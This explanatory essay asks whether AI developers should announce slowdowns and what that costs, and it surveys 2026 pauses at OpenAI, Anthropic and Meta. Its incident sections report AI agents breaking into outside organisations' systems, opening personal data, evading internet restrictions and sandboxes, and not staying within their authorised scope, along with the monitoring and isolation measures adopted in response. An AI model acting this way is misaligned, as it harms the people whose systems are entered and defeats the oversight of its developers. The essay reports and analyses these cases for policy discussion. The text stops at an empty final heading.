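# Should AI developers announce that they are slowing or pausing, and what does it cost to do so alone?

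## What can a developer slow down, and what can it say about it?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A slowdown is any deliberate choice by such a company to go more slowly than it could, for example by starting a training run late or keeping a finished model from the public for a few months. A pause is a slowdown in which one named activity stops for a time. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the public about slowdowns of their own in 2026, and neither made its slowdown depend on a rival doing the same. People still disagree about whether a company should announce a slowdown and what it gives up by slowing alone.

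The word "pause" causes some of the trouble because people use it for different things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". In the same essay, he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks. A forum user, StanislavKrym (2026), reposted that paragraph under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Both usages are defensible, since Amodei opposed stopping AI development as a whole, while the forum post was about one stage of it at one company.

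### How a frontier model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of an AI model into stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean the data. During pretraining, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and software adjusts its internal connections whenever the model gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to a particular use.

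Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. People may judge the answers or, in mathematics and programming, software may check them automatically. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with a chat window, filters and other tools, and put it to use. Internal use, by the company's own staff, often begins long before release to outsiders.

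A company can slow any one of these stages and leave the rest alone. Anthropic's six-week delay applied to pretraining. The later stages need the new base model, so delaying pretraining can push back the whole next generation. But the company can still improve the models it already has, and it can use the idle chips for that work in the meantime. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power while they work, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs.

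OpenAI slowed a different stage. In its post of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also restricted where finished models could run. A month before the post, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

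Internal use is harder for outsiders to notice, and it may be the stage that matters most for speed. Developers now use their models to help build the next ones. If those successors do the same, the result is recursive self-improvement, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, named as the main reason AI had sped up since the summer. Anthropic has since set itself a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research into making future models more capable, but it may use it for safety and security work. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches by a critic of Anthropic, objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between the two kinds of research. That is a fair complaint about any slowdown of internal use, because the same experiment can often serve both purposes.

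Finally, a developer can put a hold on release, keeping a trained model from the public. This need not slow the developer's own research, because staff can keep using the model to build its successor. A hold can also be partial. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes delays to parts of the development and release of Astra, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company planned to make the model available soon but to limit the most advanced of those skills, at first, to a small group of testers.

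Stopping one stage of development can even make AI improve faster later. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) imagined a government ban on large training runs that didn't restrict post-training, better algorithms or chip production. Progress in those areas would accumulate during the ban, so AI might improve much faster than it otherwise would have once the ban ended or someone found a way round it. Karnofsky was unsure whether such partial pauses would do good or harm. One company could produce the same effect on a smaller scale if it stopped one stage and hurried the others.

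### What a company can say, and to whom

Public statements about slowing come in four kinds, and they bind the speaker to very different degrees.

An advance commitment is a promise to slow or pause if a stated condition is met. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first prominent example. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* summarises the core idea as testing each model for dangerous abilities and holding back any that are too risky until strong enough safeguards are in place. Karnofsky, who disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, liked such policies because people can accept them without agreeing on how near the danger is. Someone who thinks the risks are decades away can still accept that certain test results would justify stopping. The weakness is that the company can rewrite the promise before the condition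 is met.

When a company announces a slowdown that is still under way, outsiders can ask when it will end and what has to change first, and the company will have to explain itself when it restarts. Outsiders lose that chance if the company discloses the slowdown only after resuming the activity, at a time it has chosen. OpenAI's post of 18 August disclosed a two-week stop that had already ended and announced a hold on the largest run, which lasted another ten days.

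A call for everyone to slow down is the loosest of the four, because it commits the speaker to nothing. Amodei's essay of September 2026 was mainly such a call, but he also made one promise, that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. These are outside assessors with almost as much access to staff and systems as an employee has.

All these statements reach several audiences at once, and each listens for something else:

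- Rivals want to know how much time they have to catch up or pull ahead.
- Investors want to know what the delay will cost and how long it will last.
- Customers want to know whether the products they depend on will arrive late or change.
- Staff want to know whether the company means what it told them when it hired them.
- Governments want to know whether there is a danger on which they ought to act.
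- Safety researchers want to know which safeguard was missing and what evidence would show that it now works.
- The public wants to know how worried to be.

A company may therefore describe the same delay in two ways. The blog Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already listed its pretraining delay as a business risk in the October 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay as a higher standard of safety. The change of tone doesn't prove bad faith, since the risk section of a prospectus exists to list what might go wrong. But someone who read only one of the two documents would have missed the other explanation. A company can also inform one audience directly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that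 it planned to delay the model.

### Alone, in step or by agreement

What rivals learn matters most when a slowdown depends on what they do. In a unilateral slowdown, a developer slows regardless of its rivals. With a matching pledge, it promises to slow if named rivals do the same. In a coordinated slowdown, several developers or governments agree on common terms.

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which run from action by one company to cooperation between countries. The first, embedded evaluators, was unilateral. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors that agree to hold back a product may violate competition law, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he wants governments to grant limited exemptions for safety-related cooperation. The third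 step would bring in other countries, above all China, and the difficulty at that stage is detecting cheating.

In June 2026 Anthropic made a matching pledge that applied only if every rival joined in, and Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept". That is right if one competitor is certain to refuse, because the company then never has to act on the pledge. The pledge may still help a rival that would like to slow but fears being the only one, since that rival learns that at least one other company says it would follow. How much this helps depends on how many companies must join before the promise takes effect. A pledge to match one named competitor is much easier to trigger than a pledge to match them all.

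A lone pause can also be a first step toward a negotiated slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), of the research group AI Futures Project, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the intention is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed, work would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. The proposal is for a country, but a company could reason the same way about its competitors, with less to bargain with.

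### The pause letter of 2023

The most famous statement about pausing AI development asked every developer to take part. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks to humanity's survival, published an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 50,000 people signed it in under two months, but no such pause followed.

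For *Why They're Worried*, a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly all the early ones with ties to MIT. They got 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some doubted that it was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

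They had other aims. Peter Reiner, of the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. Benjamin Kuipers, of the University of Michigan, explained why they might need it. He considered a pause unlikely, partly because no company trusted the others to stop as well. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was trying to reach regulators, and several others wanted the public to pay attention. One of them, Joe Kwon, said he would be happy with that side effect even if the pause never happened.

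The paper has not been peer reviewed, and 37 people who chose to answer an email cannot represent 50,000. It does support the narrower claim that informed people will sign a demand they do not expect anyone to meet, because of how it may affect those who hear it. A company can do the same, though its reasons may be less public-spirited. Tech Trenches treats Anthropic's warnings as salesmanship and notes that Amodei's second essay came out eleven days after the company's shares began trading. That timing is as consistent with a sincere essay as with a sales pitch.

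People also disagreed about whether a pause in 2023 would have achieved anything. Amodei wrote three years later that the idea had made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He compared studying the models of that period for signs of dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Karnofsky had taken the opposite view in 2023, saying that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models they had and that the world would pause at once if everyone shared his views.

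That argument is about whether to slow down. Whether to announce it is a separate decision, though people often treat the two as one. Most of the people who signed the 2023 public call for a pause had no frontier training run to stop. OpenAI told the public about its two-week stop in reinforcement learning after it had ended. A developer can also slow down without saying so at the time, which is called a quiet slowdown here, or call on the whole industry to slow while continuing at full speed itself. The same fact may even be a reason to slow down and a reason not to announce it yet. If a company discovers a hole in the security around its newest model, it has good reason to stop the training run that day and to keep quiet until it has closed the hole.

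## What have developers announced, and what did they leave out?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all announced in 2026 that they had slowed some of their work. OpenAI and Anthropic were fairly clear about how long most of their slowdowns lasted, but much vaguer about what would end them. The announcements contained very few resumption criteria (conditions a company must meet before it restarts a paused activity) that an outsider could check. Outsiders also tended to find out late, sometimes only after work had restarted.

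### Before 2026

Developers have held models back since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI published only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in steps and the full model in November. Tech Trenches describes the GPT-2 announcement as the first of many frightening announcements that doubled as publicity, and notes that Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the research team that built the model. Whatever the motive, OpenAI was more open than most developers have been since. It announced the hold at the start, and outside researchers could study the smaller versions in the meantime.

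Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a much weaker statement in April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter calling for a six-month pause. He told an event at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. He didn't say that OpenAI had ever planned to start sooner, so his statement doesn't show that the company had slowed or paused. He also said that OpenAI was doing other work on top of GPT-4 that raised its own safety questions.

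Anthropic slowed a release in February 2025 without announcing it, and the public learned of the delay from the press months later. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, safety staff warned Amodei shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model might help people make biological weapons. He was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were rushing to release their own models. He still ordered more tests, a decision he called "painful". After almost a week, staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

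### The hold on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and, according to Tech Trenches, called it too dangerous for the public. An unauthorised group got access to it on the day of the announcement. In October, Amodei wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The public therefore learned of the hold about two months after it began, and learned its length and Amodei's estimate of the lost lead about four months after it ended.

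The delay was probably four months at most, because even a company in a hurry needs some time between finishing a model and selling it, and Amodei's dates don't separate ordinary preparation from extra caution. The lost lead is also Anthropic's own estimate. Anthropic kept selling its Opus models in the meantime.

### OpenAI's August slowdown

OpenAI gave a fuller account of its summer slowdown, but in pieces. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. Axios suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing progress on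 one of its models over cyber concerns. Mythos would not be an earlier example, because Anthropic had held back the release of a model it had already built.

OpenAI disclosed that it had slowed down before it disclosed that it had also stopped some training. In a post on 18 August, it wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Scaling means making models more capable by using more computing power, data and training. By then, the two-week pause in reinforcement learning had ended, but the largest planned training run was still on hold.

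The post gave two reasons, the Hugging Face break-in and the test results for Astra. Altman was blunter with the newsletter writer Alex Heath, telling him that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This means that they sometimes acted against their developers' intentions. In the post, OpenAI said only that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour and that it was seeing "signals" from upcoming models. Someone who read only the post could have thought the pause was mainly about computer security.

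OpenAI described in some detail its conditions for restarting ordinary research jobs. Staff first had to move a job to a more isolated environment, where a single break-in would not give access to the internet or other internal networks. Software also had to monitor every reinforcement learning run and evaluation that gave tools to a model at least as capable as Sol, another OpenAI model. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the software detecting something worrying. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm, they had to stop the activity. An inspector with access to the systems could check most of these conditions.

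The condition for the largest run was less specific. OpenAI wanted to validate its safeguards and establish "more evidence of alignment" first, but it did not say how much evidence it needed or from which tests. It also did not give dates for the two-week pause or say what share of its training had stopped.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause. According to Axios, she argued on X that companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period. That is sensible if the standards are public and precise, because a company could claim to have met vague ones and restart whenever it liked.

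OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. A few days later, it said in *Path to Astra* that the new safety and security requirements were now in place and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Outsiders learned of this restart promptly, even if they could not judge whether it was justified.

The cost of the slowdown is hard to estimate. OpenAI wrote of "great cost" and delays to its frontier research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but that is separate from the cost of leaving a large training run idle.

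### Anthropic and Meta in late summer

Four days before OpenAI's post of 18 August, Anthropic said, according to Axios, that it would not need a pause on its most capable models as long as staff followed the safeguards in its new 186-page report. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

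Both statements can be true, since a company can stop training a model in some environments and continue in others. But if most of those several weeks had passed by 31 August, Anthropic had already put part of its training on hold when it explained why it did not need a pause.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed that an error had left a test environment connected to the internet, and that four models had reached real systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model found a stored password, used it to take control of an outside organisation's system and opened an individual's personal data. Anthropic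 said it had found no sign that the models were trying to evade human oversight. It suspended the cyber evaluations and paused the riskier environments in response to the incidents.

Meta gave the least detail. According to KTVU, it had its own hacking incident on 5 August, when a Muse model reached the internet through a misconfigured test and broke into another company. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security, while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. A company that mentions a delay to make that point has little reason to say much about how long it lasted or what ended it.

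### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's internal models got round a restriction on internet access. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) recounts the incident from OpenAI's own report. While trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, the model used a gap in the filtering of internet addresses to question an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began a review three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown that staff expected did not happen, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

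OpenAI stopped much more than it had in August. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), quoted the company as pausing all other training, evaluation and use with tools, "defined broadly", for its most capable models. OpenAI announced this by 25 September, within five days of the incident. The press disagreed about the reason, with the Press Trust of India's headline linking the pause to an agent bypassing internet curbs and the Associated Press tying it to discoveries that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI's condition for restarting was its own confidence that it had additional safeguards, which nobody else could verify.

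OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements had reason to believe training was still paused.

OpenAI may have kept quiet to protect other organisations' systems. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found unknown flaws in software that other organisations also use. One was in Brotli, a common data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An attacker could have used the flaw to run code on other people's systems, so it made sense to say nothing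 until Brotli's developers had released a fix. However, OpenAI could still have announced the restart without mentioning the flaw.

OpenAI's account of the tests is candid in places. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, although Exame notes that researchers had given them code and hints. After the repairs, OpenAI judged its protections good enough to resume but conceded that future models might find other gaps. It reported no way of getting online that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitoring software detecting it, which doesn't rule out routes that take some effort.

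During this pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision on 28 September. Reuters, relaying the report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, added that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. According to KTVU, OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. Training restarted on 1 October, but this did not settle what would happen to GPT-6.1 Astra, because the pause applied to research and the shelving was a hold on release. By late October the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was anticipating a version 6.2.

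### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

In his November essay, Amodei announced several measures. Most headlines were about Anthropic's decision to move pretraining from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continued.

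Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the delay had already produced results. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. The company was also setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who stole the weights could use them to run a copy of the model.

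Amodei denied that a safety or security incident, or a credible concern about one, had caused the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way for AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown. Amodei's denial applies only to the pretraining delay. In the summer, Anthropic suspended cyber evaluations and riskier training environments after incidents.

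Besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back the full internal deployment of one of them. Scripps News quotes Amodei as saying that the setbacks had led to "costly delays". Tech Trenches gives something like a criterion for ending the release pause, which it describes as lasting until there are improvements in Anthropic's misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The pause cannot have been in place for long, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The delay to internal deployment got less attention, although it may have slowed Anthropic more.

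According to Nolan, Anthropic had also indefinitely transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months. Most came from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi, so 100 people are about 2% of the company. They are a larger share of the people who build its models, though, and moving them slows work on the next model.

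### Fourteen days, or sixty to ninety

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research is the year's only measure with an exact restart rule. Anyone who knew the day training finished could work out the day the wait ends.

Amodei proposed that the law require frontier developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build its successor, which is more than four times as long as Anthropic's own wait. Reuters took the gap as a sign of investor pressure to keep releasing models. Amodei defended Anthropic's shorter wait by saying that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

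A better defence of the gap is that a legal wait would hold back all the leading developers together, so none would lose ground to another, whereas Anthropic's own 14-day wait holds back only Anthropic. A developer can consistently want 90 days for everyone and accept only 14 alone. But the shorter wait makes the experiment a weak test of the proposal. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its next major models 48 days later. If each release had started a 60-day wait, the first wait would still have been running when the next models arrived, and Anthropic would have had to do all its capabilities research with older models. With a 14-day wait, its researchers would have had Opus 5.5 for about five weeks before the next release. Release dates are only a rough guide to when training ends, and not every release advances the frontier, but the two rules would clearly affect a developer's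 research very differently.

### The delay in the prospectus

Investors may have known about the pretraining delay for five weeks by then, because Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus disclosed a recent decision to delay pretraining the company's next base model "for more than a month" to better protect the weights against theft. NDTV, carrying a Reuters report, independently describes the same passage. Neither account reports that Anthropic gave a start date.

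Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its safety measures might leave its models improving more slowly than those of less cautious competitors. The warning was easy to miss in a document that, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, runs to 335 pages, 93 of them about risks. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes the warning and reports that models less than six months old had brought in more than 80% of the last quarter's revenue, which explains why the filing included it.

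Tech Trenches reads the prospectus and the essay as describing the same delay, and this is very likely right. Both concern the pretraining of a new frontier model and the security of its weights, and "more than a month" fits "at least six weeks". A decision made before 26 October also fits a run that Anthropic had planned to start in November. But the stated purpose grew. In October, according to press reports, Anthropic mentioned only protection against theft. By 30 November it also wanted better alignment. Either the company gave investors only the part of the reason that mattered to them, or it found a second use for the time after deciding on the delay.

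Thezvi read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators unilaterally, but that any other pacing had to happen across the industry. Five weeks later, Amodei announced a waiting period and a release hold that did not depend on any rival. Thezvi's reading was therefore too strong, though perhaps only slightly, because the unilateral wait is small compared with the one Amodei wants for everyone.

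### The cases side by side

The reasons in this table are the ones the companies gave, or that the press reported on their behalf.

| Case | What slowed | How long | Reason given | When the public learned | Condition for restarting | What went on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 (2019) | Release of the full model | February to November | Fake news and spam | At the start | None fixed in advance | Research; release of smaller versions |
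| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2023) | Possibly nothing; training had not begun | "Some time" | None | April 2023 | None | Work on top of GPT-4 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Release | Days | Possible help with biological weapons | Months later, from the press | Reassuring test results | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | General release | February to June | Danger in public hands | April; length and cost in October | Unclear | Sale of Opus models |
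| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's cyber skills | 18 August, after it had ended | Safer research environments and wider monitoring | Smaller runs, other research, customer products |
| OpenAI, August | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | As above | 18 August, during the hold | Validated safeguards and more evidence of alignment, with no threshold | As above |
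| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations; riskier training environments | Several weeks | Models had entered real systems during tests | 31 August | Unclear | Work on its most capable models |
| Meta, Muse model | Launch | Unclear | Safety and security | By mid-September | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | A model got round internet restrictions | By 25 September; restart on 23 October | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards | Service to customers |
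| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | 28 September, from the press | Unclear | Frontier training, from 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, to January | Better security and alignment | 30 November; probably 26 October for readers of the prospectus | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Smaller-scale research; sale of existing models |
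| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Safeguards had to catch up | 30 November | Better misuse classifiers | Sale of models already released |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days | To slow recursive self-improvement | 30 November | The end of the 14 days | Safety and security work with the new model |

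## Why say it publicly instead of slowing down quietly?

Suppose that Anthropic delays its next pretraining run by six weeks, uses the time for security work, and has to decide whether to say so publicly. The delay and the work are the same either way, but an announcement changes what rivals, lawmakers, employees and attackers know, and may change how they act. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) asked for a pause that would be "public and verifiable" and include every key developer. A company that slows alone has to decide whether publicity is useful without the other developers.

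### Reasons to tell people

A rival can't match a slowdown it doesn't know about. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show why this matters with a model of two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between the two. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Both race if that risk is low, but if it is high enough, two equally capable firms can both find it profitable to go no faster than safety research, since each expects the other to respond if it speeds up.

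Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm's progress stays hidden from its rival for a period *L*, such as the months between building a model and releasing it. A firm that secretly works at full speed has a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) by the time its rival finds out. If safety research advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5) and the lag is six months, that lead is three months of full-speed work. With a lag of one month, it is only about two weeks. A longer lag makes it harder to keep both firms at the slower pace, so firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release.

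That is an argument for regularly disclosing how capable a company's models are, which goes well beyond announcing a delay. A rival that learns a training run has moved from November to January still doesn't know what the company has running internally. The rival also has to want to slow down. In the slower-paced equilibrium of the same model, a firm that is behind always races to catch up, so a leader that announces a pause should expect its followers to keep racing at least until they catch up.

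Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are more hopeful. In *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), they argue that opponents are much less likely to race against someone who holds back, partly because a developer that races convinces the others that they must race too. They are more confident that racing changes opponents' beliefs than that it changes their actual incentives. If the effect works through beliefs, a developer that slows down quietly loses most of the benefit.

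Announcing a slowdown can also show voters and lawmakers how dangerous insiders believe AI to be. A delay costs money, so it may be better evidence of that belief than an essay. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so make robust public debate harder. Amodei lists publishing detailed risk analyses as one way a single company can improve oversight of the industry. But the public learns only the reasons a company chooses to give. OpenAI, for example, said less about misaligned models in its August post than Altman told a journalist.

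A public statement also makes the company easier to hold accountable. An executive can quickly cancel a quiet slowdown and explain it to almost nobody, but staff, journalists and former employees can compare a public statement with what the company does next. This only works if the statement is specific enough for them to tell whether the company has broken it. A company could get part of the benefit by telling only its employees, since they are best placed to notice a broken promise. But an employee who objected would have nothing public to point to, and might have to leak confidential information to make the complaint.

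A public slowdown may make the next one easier, at that company or another. Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Recruits can't cite a practice they have never heard of. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the mechanism but worries that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance.

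One developer copied another at least once in 2026, when OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators. But admitting evaluators delays a developer much less than pausing does. A precedent can also set the standard too low. If other developers copy Anthropic's 14-day wait, they may come to treat 14 days as long enough to be responsible, although Amodei himself wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

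The remaining argument for disclosure is that a company owes people information about any serious risk it exposes them to without asking, even if disclosure does no good. This is hard to dispute when outsiders have already suffered an incident, such as a model breaking into their systems. It is less convincing as a reason to announce a delay in training, because a company can describe a danger without saying what it has delayed. And publishing an unrepaired security flaw could leave the same people worse off. Amodei's proposed law makes a similar distinction, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Companies would have to disclose serious incidents publicly, but they could give the most sensitive risk material to evaluators or regulators without publishing it.

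### Reasons to keep quiet

An announcement may reveal that a dangerous capability exists and that others could soon reach it. Knowing this helps a rival or a hostile government decide where to put its researchers and chips, even if it doesn't know how the capability was developed. The news can also make other developers less careful, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also announcing a breakthrough. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when a competitor announces a breakthrough, other developers feel pressure to respond with their own releases and often cut short their planned safety evaluations.

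A company can often announce a delay without revealing the capability behind it. The reasons Anthropic gave in November, security and alignment, gave rivals no research leads. But people guess when a company is vague, and Amodei's essay appeared after a weekend of rumours about encryption. Silence makes most sense when the capability would surprise attackers and the delay alone would reveal it.

Rivals may also use the announcement to time their moves. If they know that Anthropic won't start pretraining before January, they can schedule a launch during the pause or compete harder for its customers. This matters less if a rival already trains as fast as its chips allow, because it can't speed up in response, though its sales staff can still use the news. Anthropic could keep the end date private, but then outsiders couldn't tell whether it had paused for longer than planned or restarted early.

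If a developer announces that it is slowing down, critics will call it marketing. Amodei wrote in September that informing the public about risks had brought Anthropic accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping the rules to suit itself). Within days, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company asking everyone to slow down was "currently winning that AI race".

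David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council of science advisers, made the accusation after the November essay. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his claim that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the law to cover any model whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. Frontier models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, so Sacks argued that the rule would cover start-ups that could not afford to comply.

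His complaint is about the law Anthropic wants, and it would apply even if Anthropic had never delayed anything. A company that announced a delay without asking for legislation would give critics less to object to. Secrecy doesn't remove the suspicion either, since a slowdown that leaks looks like something the company was hiding. The Future of Life Institute was accused of fuelling hype with its 2023 letter and answered, in effect, that AI systems really were becoming that capable. A warning should be judged by whether such a claim is true, but a non-profit can give that answer more easily than a company that sells the systems.

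Publicity also makes restarting awkward. A company that stopped because of a danger has to say what has changed, and it may prolong a pause that is no longer useful, or avoid starting one, for fear of the headlines when it restarts. Supporters of disclosure want this awkwardness because it makes the company justify itself. It becomes a real problem when the company never said what it was waiting for. A fixed period, such as Anthropic's 14 days, avoids most of the awkwardness because the company doesn't have to justify restarting on the date it announced.

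Finally, people may pay less attention to announcements if they are repeated. If each pause ends without a disaster, people may decide that there was never any danger, even if the pause prevented a disaster. One signatory of the 2023 letter later wrote on a forum that the letter had been somewhat premature, and that early calls for a pause can use up the political will for a later one. Another participant replied that a clear statement of what experts believe doesn't lose its effect in this way, and that people can keep citing it for years.

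The reply works for beliefs but less well for a series of pauses. A better remedy, which came up in another forum discussion, is for the company to say at the start what the pause is for and what would count as success. If it says it is pausing to replace a faulty security system and then replaces it, the pause doesn't look like a false alarm even if it ends uneventfully.

### When silence counts as bad news

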